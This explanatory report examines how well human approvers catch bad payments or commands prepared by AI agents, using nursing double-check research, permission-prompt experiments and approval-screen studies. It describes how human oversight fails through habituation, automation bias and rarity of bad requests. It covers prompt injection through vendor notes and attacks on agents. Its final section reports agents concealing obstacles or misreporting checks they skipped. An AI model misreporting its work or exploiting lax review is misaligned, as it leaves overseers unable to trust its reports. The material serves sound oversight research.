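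Policy left the other 1,577 doses to the nurses' judgment, and they chose to double-check 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the double-checked doses, and the errors that did occur were potentially less serious. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help has a particular doubt, so the colleague knows what to look for. Because the checks weren't assigned at random, the nurses who chose them may also have been more careful to begin with. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

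Earlier studies had mixed results. Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 of them in 2019 and rated only three as good quality. The largest, a trial published in 1992, covered 129,234 doses on geriatric wards in Australia. Wards switched between single and double checks, and the error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. By that measure, the second nurse removed about 29% of the errors, far less than the 80% in the example of two careful, independent approvers. The trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports, so it probably missed some errors.

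A Finnish study of 1,058 doses found a stronger effect, with the odds of an error 56% lower after a double check, but it was observational. In a US trial of insulin injections, an apparent benefit was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the same nurses giving many of the injections. Nurses in that trial's double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the records of the single-check group. This difference would tend to make double-checking look better than it was.

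The closest thing to a laboratory test is *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018). It randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to a single-check or double-check group and had them care for a simulated patient, with two errors planted. According to Koyama's review, 9% of the single-check group and 33% of the double-check group caught a wrong dose, while 54% and 100% caught a wrong drug.

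If one nurse catches 9% of dose errors, two nurses checking independently should catch about 17%, but the double-check group caught 33%. This is probably because the groups handled different drugs. The double-check group gave insulin, which nurses may treat with more caution regardless of policy. The groups were also small, so the estimates are very uncertain.

Nurses also skip some parts of the check much more than others. In another study in Koyama's review, observers watched nurses give 2,000 doses at a children's hospital. The nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but the dose calculation only 30% of the time. Recalculating a dose takes more work than confirming a name. A payment approver who confirms the supplier and the amount but does not trace the bank account may similarly be skipping the step that takes more work.

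### Why the second check becomes a formality

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies to find out why nurses omit double checks. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the absence of a second nurse. Some nurses also thought the risk was too low to justify the check.

Some hospital staff see the second signature mainly as paperwork. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation and interviews in children's units, describes how primed checks developed to satisfy a rule that two nurses must sign. The researchers judged the process "performative at best." One nurse saw no point in repeating every step for a dose that had been correct for the last three shifts. An approver could easily reason the same way about a supplier the firm pays every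 month, and would usually be right.

Sharing responsibility may itself reduce effort. Psychologists call this social loafing and have observed it in group tasks such as pulling a rope, where people tend to pull less hard than they do alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest that double-checking may shift responsibility between the two nurses and lower each one's attention, but they did not measure this. The size of the effect for payments is unknown. Checking an invoice is very different from pulling a rope, and an approver whose name is on the record may work harder than an anonymous member of a team.

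Differences in rank can also weaken a second check. According to Koyama's review, a junior nurse may hesitate to correct a senior colleague, and observers saw this happen in the simulation by Douglass and colleagues. Firms that route payments from a junior to a senior approver could have a related problem if the junior approver expects the senior one to catch anything important, and the senior one assumes that the junior has done the detailed work.

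### What a second approver is still good for

Weak evidence that double checks work does not show that they fail. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient-safety organization, made this case in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed with Koyama and colleagues that good studies were scarce, but argued that hospitals should keep using independent double checks selectively.

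Second checkers can catch many errors under favourable conditions. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* lists detection rates from several studies. In one, independent double checks caught 95% of errors, regardless of workload or time on shift. A review of drug errors in anaesthesia gives a rate of 58%. In a simulation, second nurses using a checklist caught only 15% of wrong-patient errors, but 80% when the checklist included an instruction to verify the patient's identity. These rates vary too widely for any single figure from medicine to serve as the catch rate of a second payment approver.

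A check can help even when it is not independent. In a trial with 1,680 patients at six French emergency departments, doctors presented cases to each other three times a day and the listener gave feedback. 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* reports a significant fall in adverse events, mainly due to fewer near misses. The listener depended on the presenter's account, much as in a primed check. But the listener had to respond to the case, which takes more thought than signing, and the doctors were discussing clinical decisions that a colleague might reasonably question.

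Dual authorization also protects a firm against its own staff. An employee who can both create and release a payment can steal alone. If the firm requires a second person, the thief has to recruit or deceive a colleague, and risks dismissal and prosecution if the colleague notices.

This deterrent can work even when the second approver misses most fraud. Suppose the approver has a 40% chance of catching each fraudulent payment. An employee who attempts five thefts then has a 92% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.6⁵). A cautious employee might not try at all, and the firm would never know which thefts its rule had prevented. The 92% figure is too high if the employee has found a type of payment that the approver never examines, because repeated attempts then don't raise the chance of being caught.

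Deterrence is much weaker against an outsider in another country, who has no job to lose. It also doesn't prevent honest errors such as Citibank's, or stop a payment agent from matching an invoice to the wrong supplier. A firm that replaces its clerk with an agent removes one potential thief, which may remove part of the reason for a second approver, but the firm still needs to watch the people who can change the agent's settings or the vendor list.

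### When both approvers read the same summary

Koyama and colleagues distinguish two sources of error, a distinction that is useful for payments prepared by an agent. Some errors arise within one person, such as a lapse of attention. A second person is unlikely to have the same lapse at the same moment, so almost any second look helps. Other errors have an outside cause, such as an illegible prescription, that can mislead both people. A second check is more likely to help with these if the first person has not already given the second an answer.

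An error in an agent-written summary can mislead both approvers, because both read it. Suppose the agent matches the carton invoice to the wrong supplier and writes that the bank details agree with the vendor record. The department manager and the finance officer may work in different buildings and never speak to each other, but if both rely on that sentence, it biases their checks in the same way.

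To vary the earlier example, suppose that in 10 of 100 bad payments the summary hides the problem so well that anyone who relies on it will approve. Each approver independently misses one in nine of the other 90. One approver alone misses 20 in total, the same 20% as before. Two approvers both miss the 10 hidden ones and about 1 of the others, or roughly 11, compared with 4 if all their misses were independent. A third approver brings the total down to just over 10, and adding more can't bring it below 10 while everyone relies on the same summary.

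Two approvers are still partly independent. One may notice a wrong amount in the summary that the other skimmed past. They may also know different things. The manager knows whether the cartons arrived, and the finance officer may remember that the supplier has always used a different bank. At Pathé, the head office, which had not taken part in the emails, saw withdrawals from its cash pool and asked the question that exposed the fraud.

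No published experiment seems to compare two approvers who share an agent's summary with two who consult separate records. The children's hospital study comes closest, and its primed checks did not significantly reduce errors. An agent's summary could be more accurate than a hurried colleague's account, in which case fewer bad payments would reach the approvers. The second approver would still be poorly placed to catch the ones that the summary got wrong.

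## How often do people catch a bad request among many good ones?

The catch rates used so far, such as 80% for a careful approver, were assumptions. Researchers have begun to measure how well people supervise AI agents, but mostly in software development, where agents ask to run commands rather than pay bills. In the largest test, people caught about one bad request in seven.

### One dangerous command in a long session

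Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software on a user's computer and has traditionally asked permission before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 the company announced that an automated classifier would make most of these decisions by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor.

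The testers did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved, and Anthropic compared the answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

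| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the bad commands, and the classifier caught 89%. With so many testers, chance would shift the human figure by only about two percentage points either way. The table also shows some overlap between what testers and the classifier missed. Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but would have refused about 16 if the misses were unrelated.

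Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the drop would reflect their habits rather than fatigue. That probably doesn't fully explain a drop of more than two thirds, but the published figures aren't enough to be sure.

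The company also doesn't give a false rejection rate for the testers. Someone who refused 14% of all prompts at random would also catch about 14% of the dangerous ones. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts. If the testers were equally reluctant to refuse, they did notice some of the danger, at least early on. By the end of a long session, they caught 5% of the dangerous prompts, which is not much better than the 3% they would catch by refusing at random at the ordinary rate.

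Users approve 97% of permission prompts in real work. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A careful reviewer would approve nearly all of those too.

When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, so they are evidently willing to refuse the agent when they have something to judge. But this figure doesn't measure how often they catch bad plans either, because a user may reject a sound plan in favour of another approach. In a finance department, a plan would be more like a proposal to change suppliers, and a permission prompt more like one line in a payment run.

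### Would payment approvers do better?

The testers' situation differed from a payment approver's in several ways, and the differences do not all favour the same side.

| Difference | Likely effect on the testers' catch rate |
|---|---|
| The testers had no money or real project at stake | Lower than in payments |
| Prompts interrupted their work, while approving is part of a finance officer's job | Lower |
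| Anthropic was about to launch the classifier | Lower, if the choice of task favoured software |
| They knew that someone was evaluating them | Probably higher |
| Anyone who read the command could see the danger | Higher |
| One prompt in every session was bad, while an approver may go months without a fraud | Higher |

Higher stakes would probably help people catch somewhat more bad requests. In visual-search experiments, where people look for an object in a picture, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, though how often a target appeared still mattered more than the reward. Even with real money at stake, Pathé's executives approved €19.2 million of fraudulent payments despite their doubts.

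The effect of being in a test is harder to judge. People usually try harder when someone is watching, but the testers may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage.

How obvious the danger is may matter most. A tester could spot it just by reading the command, but an approver can read every word of a payment request and still not know that the account belongs to a thief. A duplicate invoice or an absurd amount is closer to what the testers faced. For a well-disguised fraud, 13.6% may be too optimistic if the approver looks only at the screen.

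Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the comparison between people and software. The company published the study in a product announcement, one week before it began changing the default. The vendor recorded the testers' answers, so there is no particular reason to doubt the count of 143. But the gap between people and software would look wider than it is elsewhere if the dangerous commands were easy for software to recognize and the testers had little reason to care. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

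A smaller study tested a situation closer to approving payments and found a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited US residents who did not work in the software industry to supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action.

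This group blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Two of the unrequested actions were purchases, $12 of travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass. Twelve people approved the insurance and 11 approved the lounge pass, so roughly two thirds refused each. The participants spent about eight seconds on each decision.

The "bad" requests here were milder than fraud. A participant who approved the insurance may have wanted it. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would find helpful. The group's catch rate on the other six actions was about 68%.

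The task was easier than Anthropic's because the prompts described each action in plain language and gave the amount, the session ended after 18 decisions, and bad requests were common, at 39% of the total. No real money moved, and the purchases were tiny by a firm's standards, so 60% is no better than 13.6% as an estimate for supplier invoices.

Why people miss bad requests matters as much as how many they miss, because different causes call for different remedies. *Habituation* is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, so it should grow with the number of requests a person has seen. Automation bias should depend on whether a machine did the work, and the low-prevalence effect should depend on how rarely a request is bad. After 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers had seen many requests, all from a machine and almost all harmless, so any or all of these causes could explain their low catch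 rate.

### Getting used to the prompt

The best field evidence on habituation to AI agents comes from code review. On GitHub, a site where programmers share software, a proposed change is called a pull request, and a reviewer can approve it, comment on it or ask for changes. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. The data covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

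The researchers found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of a reviewer's experience, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

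Better code could also explain these figures. The agents received updates during the period, and nobody measured the quality of their work over time. Yu and colleagues argue that the fall in comments points to habituation, because reviewers who had good reason to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. But a reviewer who reads good code closely may find nothing to comment on, which weakens this argument.

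Approval also rose with a reviewer's own experience, and the calendar date explained little beyond that. This is harder to attribute to better code, because software updates should have affected new and experienced reviewers at the same time. However, experienced reviewers may have learned to give the agents tasks that agents do well, in which case their growing approval would be justified.

The median time between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because the queue grew and not because reviewers spent longer reading. A finance department that measured only how long payments wait for approval could likewise mistake a backlog for careful review.

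For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. People probably overstate how careful they are, and Anthropic's testers might well have described themselves the same way.

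Three quarters of the respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it relies on the bad request looking unusual. It would help with a sudden $2 million wire to a new payee, but would do little against a forged invoice for the packaging supplier's usual $17,480.

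Other users don't read the prompts because they have switched them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not include enough information for users to decide, which is more a problem of screen design than of attention. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

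### Trusting the machine's work

Unlike habituation, which can occur with requests from anyone, automation bias is specific to machines. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on this bias and applies it to people who supervise agents. It also describes anchoring, a related tendency to agree with a system more often after seeing its answer before forming one's own.

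Their review suggests how the bias works. People take fluent writing or citations as signs that a text is accurate. Experienced programmers assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it has passed automated tests. An approver could likewise accept a payment because the agent has explained it clearly and marked the three-way match as complete. Each of these signs is some evidence of good work, but is not sufficient on its own.

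The review also predicts that the problem will worsen with use. In 1983, Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less its operator practices, and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. A finance officer who stops matching invoices because an agent does it may, after a year or two, be slower to notice a bad match. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of declining skills in several fields, but their position paper argues for design changes and doesn't measure how many bad requests an approver misses because an agent made them.

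Neither Anthropic nor Yan included a group whose requests came from a person, so their results cannot separate automation bias from ordinary inattention. To measure the difference, researchers could give finance staff the same invoices with planted errors, tell half of the staff that a clerk had prepared them and the other half that an agent had, and compare how many errors each group caught.

The GitHub study offers a rough comparison of this kind. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's, so they were initially more sceptical of agents. By June, they were approving agents' work about 10 percentage points more often than people's. Yu and colleagues drew both sets from the same projects, which makes a general rise in leniency an unlikely explanation.

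The reversal suggests that trust in an agent builds up with exposure. But the agents' work may also have improved relative to the human contributors', in which case the reviewers were right to trust it more. A firm that introduces a payment agent could see the same pattern, with strict checking in the first month and much less after six months.

### When bad requests are rare

Most payments that reach an approver are good, and rarity alone makes bad ones easier to miss. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites this result and lists later studies that found the same effect with letters, road hazards, baggage X-rays, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions.

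*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the low-prevalence effect occurs even in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and that researchers have found it hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most one picture in ten. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only one raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. Searching in pairs did not raise detection, which is a further reason not to expect too much from dual authorization.

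One explanation is that people learn to expect few targets and so stop looking sooner, which is reasonable when they nearly always find nothing. In *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015) describe earlier findings that when targets are rare, people find fewer of them and decide faster that nothing is there.

A simple model shows how far this could go without any loss of skill. Suppose an approver gives each payment a suspicion score. The scores of good payments follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of bad payments follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 2, both in standard deviations. The approver refuses every payment above some threshold. Let *p* be the share of payments that are bad, and let *k* be the cost of missing a bad payment divided by the cost of refusing a good one. The threshold that minimizes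 the expected cost is then:

1 + ½ ln[(1 − p) / (k·p)]

The table shows this for a case where half the payments are bad and for the earlier example of 5 bad payments in 1,000.

| Share of bad payments | Cost of a miss compared with a wrong refusal | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 84% | 16% |
| 0.5% | Equal | 5% | 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 100 times as high | 74% | 9% |

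The approver is equally able to tell good payments from bad in every row. When missing a bad payment counts the same as refusing a good one and bad payments are rare, refusing is hardly ever worthwhile, so the catch rate drops sharply. It fell much less among real searchers in Wolfe's experiment. In the last row, an approver who treats a miss as 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal recovers most of the catch rate but refuses about 90 good payments in every 1,000.

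For the firm, losing $18,400 is much worse than an unnecessary phone call to a supplier. The approver may see it differently if refusals lead to complaints and careless approvals usually go unnoticed. In this model, a low catch rate can be a response to incentives, and telling the approver to concentrate would not raise it.

Another explanation is that people's minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most of the misses of rare targets to wandering attention. An approver who cares about catching fraud may still miss it for the same reason.

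Visual search is only a partial model for payments. A screener can see a weapon in an X-ray, but an approver can recognize a false bank account only by comparing it with other information. Participants in laboratory searches also make hundreds of quick decisions about similar pictures, while a finance officer may know the suppliers personally. The general finding that people look less thoroughly for what they seldom find seems likely to hold for payments, but the size of the effect is unknown.

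Even among studies of AI agents, the rarity of bad requests does not fully explain how often people catch them. Bad requests were far more common in Yan's study than in Anthropic's, and people caught far more of them, which fits the low-prevalence effect. But Yan also tested a group for whom a model approved eight routine actions and left the other ten for people to review, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the bad requests, slightly less than the group that saw everything, even though most of the requests it reviewed were bad. People in the group may not have realized this.

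*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a study of approval screens, considers habituation the dominant risk when violations are rare and recommends varying the frequency of violations in future experiments. Varying the number of earlier prompts as well would show how much each factor contributes.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

In 2022, a Citigroup trader mistakenly approved an absurd order with real money at stake. The order was to sell shares, not make a payment, and the trader was checking their own order rather than a request from an AI agent or another person. Two UK regulators later fined Citigroup's London broker-dealer a total of about £61.6 million over its trading controls, and their notices describe what appeared on the trader's screen.

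On the morning of May 2, a UK public holiday, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created an order for $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The trader then checked the size of the order in a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by their price. The price data was unavailable that morning, so the software used −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected number for a sale. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

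At 08:56, a window showed a trader 711 warnings in a single list, with only 18 visible without scrolling. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all," and chose to override without reading to the end. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The trader dismissed the other 646 with one click.

The most useful warning, about the order's total value, was at the bottom of the list. A trader who scrolled that far would have learned only that the value could not be found because market data was missing. The missing data therefore weakened both the field the trader checked and the warning that should have backed it up, much as a shared summary can mislead two approvers.

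The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A final confirmation window then showed that the rest was worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended. The trader clicked "OK." This time the correct value was on the screen, in a short message that needed no scrolling.

Habituation is a plausible explanation, but it isn't established because neither notice states how often traders saw such windows. The PRA observed that traders could easily click through the warnings. Relying on the faulty value field looks more like automation bias, and after seeing the expected number there, the trader may have treated everything that followed as a formality. The trader may also not have been looking for an order this large because one was so unlikely.

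Another desk, covering for absent colleagues, received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. The trader noticed the problem at 09:07, when a separate risk system showed a large and growing position in the wrong direction. Three minutes later he or she cancelled the rest of the order. By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. As at Medidata and Pathé, the discovery came from information outside the original request.

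### No measured catch rate for payment approvers

There appears to be no published catch rate for accounts-payable or treasury approvers, whether a clerk or an AI agent prepared the payments. Neither fraud losses nor approval logs can be used to calculate one.

A firm could measure how often its own reviewers catch bad requests by planting test payments. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes giving reviewers harmless but materially incorrect proposals, which would be blocked before they take effect. It argues that if people approve proposals as a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy allows. The paper also proposes recording how long each approval takes and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal.

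For the carton supplier, a test might be a copy of a genuine invoice with one digit of the bank account number changed. The firm would need a separate control to block the payment if the approver missed the change. The firm should also count refusals of good payments during the same period, so an approver could not score well by refusing everything.

Small tests give imprecise estimates of the catch rate. An approver who catches 16 of 20 planted payments scores 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 92%. A firm may therefore need to combine results from several approvers or run the test over many months.

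The firm also has to decide what counts as bad. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people labelling 125 agent actions agreed only moderately on which were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A payment involving a stolen bank account is clearly bad, but two managers could reasonably disagree about whether to approve an expensive software subscription.

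Testing would probably also raise the share of bad payments that approvers catch, so the measured rate would be higher than the rate before testing began. If 5 of 1,000 payments are bad and the firm adds 20 bad test payments, an approver sees five times as many bad payments as before. Research on rare targets suggests that the approver would then catch a larger share of them.

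## Can approvers judge a payment from what the agent shows them?

Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, even though the danger was visible on the screen. A payment approver may see only correct details and still send money to a thief, because the payment agent made a mistake days earlier.

### A bank account changed on Monday

Suppose a criminal breaks into the packaging supplier's email account and writes to the food company on Monday that the supplier has changed banks. The payment agent finds that the message comes from the address on file and updates the vendor record. Nobody phones the supplier. The genuine $17,480 invoice for the cartons arrives on Wednesday and does not mention a bank account. On Friday, the agent asks a finance officer to approve the payment.

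| Line on Friday's screen | True? | Missing from the screen |
|---|---|---|
| The payee is an approved supplier | Yes | A criminal controls the account on its record |
| The amount matches the order and the delivery | Yes | Nothing, since the firm does owe this sum |
| The bank account matches the vendor record | Yes | The agent changed that record on Monday because of one email |

The finance officer could check all three lines and find nothing wrong. To find a reason to refuse, the officer would need to know when the account changed, who asked for the change and whether anyone confirmed it by phone. The firm's systems may well hold this information from Monday, but Friday's request doesn't include it. A person who had to approve the change on Monday would have had a better chance of stopping the fraud.

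*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* calls this kind of fault a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognize it only by connecting the request to earlier events. A local violation, such as a payment to a supplier the firm has blocked, is visible in the request itself. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text in a vendor's note misleads the agent into copying the full invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless.

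An agent's notes can mislead an approver even when no criminal is involved. *TRACE* (2026) includes a worked example in which an agent follows an outdated procedure to process a $45,000 consulting invoice. Company policy now requires the procurement department to review invoices above $25,000. The vendor's record is flagged for that review, and the purchase order lists procurement's approval as pending, but the agent acts on neither. It notes that the vendor is approved and low-risk and that the purchase order matches. An approver who read only these notes would see several true statements and no sign of the missing review.

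### Four screens for the same request

Showing approvers more of the history seems to help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 unpaid volunteers reviewed an imaginary agent's requests involving email, documents and purchasing. Each used one of four screens and made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were malicious.

The simplest screen gave a short description of the next action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect just above the buttons. In the auditor example, this screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The volunteer still had to decide whether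 this broke the user's rule.

| Screen | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instructions and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with linked consequences | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers approved 55.0% of the malicious requests with the plainest screen and 24.2% with the linked one, a drop of 30.8 percentage points. Adding information accounted for 22.5 of those points.

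The benefit of reorganizing the same information is much less certain. After adjusting for differences between volunteers and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the linked screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under their statistical model, ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the linked screen probably helps but may make no difference.

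Volunteers with fuller screens also refused more good requests, so part of their higher catch rate could reflect general suspicion. But they were better at telling good requests from bad ones, too. In the bell-curve model used earlier for suspicion scores, the distance between good and bad requests would be about 1.3 standard deviations with the plainest screen and 1.8 with the linked one.

These rates would not carry over to a finance department, where bad payments are rare. If 5 of 1,000 payments were bad, then at these rates an approver using the linked screen would refuse about 141 good payments to stop about 4 bad ones, which a firm would probably not tolerate for long. Decisions also took about twice as long with the linked screen as with the plainest one, and the extra time would add up over hundreds of payments.

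Linking the steps did not help volunteers catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such malicious requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the linked screen. The numbers are small, but they may mean that one sentence is too short to explain a long chain. Monday's bank change should be easier to explain, because the whole fraud depends on a single earlier step.

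The volunteers also had the advantage of seeing correct statements on their screens. In a firm, software would have to work these out. The researchers built a monitor that records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's own account. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For cumulative violations, it detected 86.2% with complete records and 63.8% with partial ones. Accounts-payable records are often partial in this way, since a call to a supplier may not be recorded in the software. The researchers warn that a confident but wrong statement could itself cause automation bias, and they have not yet tested whether people would notice one.

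### Easier to read, but no more accurate

A trace is a log of an agent's steps and reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check traces, each with 12 participants. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that operates a web browser for its user.

In the first study, participants found the traces long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The agent and its user got it wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In another task, the log wrongly showed that the agent had added three items to a food order, when the basket held only two. The participant believed the log, and reading it more carefully would not have revealed the error.

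The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants found the most errors with a summary built around what the task required and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. An approver could easily reason the same way about Friday's payment request. The agent has taken sensible steps by identifying the supplier, matching the invoice and comparing the bank account with the record, but approving the payment would still send the money to a thief.

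For the third study, the researchers built a new screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants these figures are rough, but false confidence is a serious risk for payments because an approver who feels sure about a bank account has no reason to phone the supplier.

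The large gain in the four-screen study came from giving people facts that the plainest screen had left out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues instead changed how they presented the agent's work to people who already had a detailed trace. In both studies, the benefit of rearranging existing facts was uncertain. People also may not read a full trace outside an experiment. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb.

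### When an outsider has manipulated the agent

The email on Monday gave the agent false information. An outsider can also manipulate an agent into working against its own user. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how often people notice this. In the study, 303 people recruited online each completed three of nine possible tasks with an agent's help. The tasks included choosing a job candidate, answering email and comparing travel options, and every task contained an attack.

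The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about security. Afterwards, they asked them whether anything had seemed unusual and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| A notice shown once, at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

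Far fewer people could explain what was wrong. The rate was 2.7% with the opening notice and 17.2% with the interrupting alert.

The differences between the warnings are less precise than they look. The paper describes its method as using about 100 people per warning, but its results list 183, 60 and 60. If the smaller groups are right, the gap between 20.0% and 25.0% is three people. The paper also reports that 85 participants, or 28%, noticed an attack, which is higher than any of the three rates. The percentages may therefore refer to tasks, not people. It still seems fairly safe to conclude that most attacks went unnoticed and that the opening notice helped least.

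The alert worked best when people could check the problem easily. On a web-search task, the share who noticed something rose from 9.8% with the opening notice to 50% with the alert. On a travel task in which the agent overstated a competitor's price, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Checking a suspicious bank account is more like the travel task, because the approver has to look elsewhere or phone someone.

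Warnings could also backfire. People who missed an attack despite the reminder or the alert often said they trusted the agent more afterwards. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. A prominent notice about fraud checks on a payment screen could reassure an approver in the same way.

People's confidence in their ability to spot problems was a poor guide to how many attacks they noticed. Those who began with high confidence noticed 8.0%, and the less confident noticed 8.9%. Technical professionals did slightly worse than other users, but the difference could be due to chance, and Li and colleagues leave open whether the same would hold for experts in finance.

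None of the tasks was a supplier payment, and people who notice something odd may still approve a request. The study also couldn't measure false suspicion, because participants never worked with an honest agent. Its rates are best taken as evidence that people seldom suspect an agent they have asked for help, not as estimates of how often approvers would catch a bad payment.

### When the agent misreports its own work

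An agent's account of a payment can be false even if no outsider has interfered. The agent may choose the evidence, write the justification and report which checks it has completed. If it could not open the vendor file, the approver may have no way of finding out unless the agent reports it.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks, each with a built-in obstacle such as a broken file reader or a document that did not exist. The instructions did not encourage the agents to mislead anyone. Another AI model judged whether each agent disclosed the problem.

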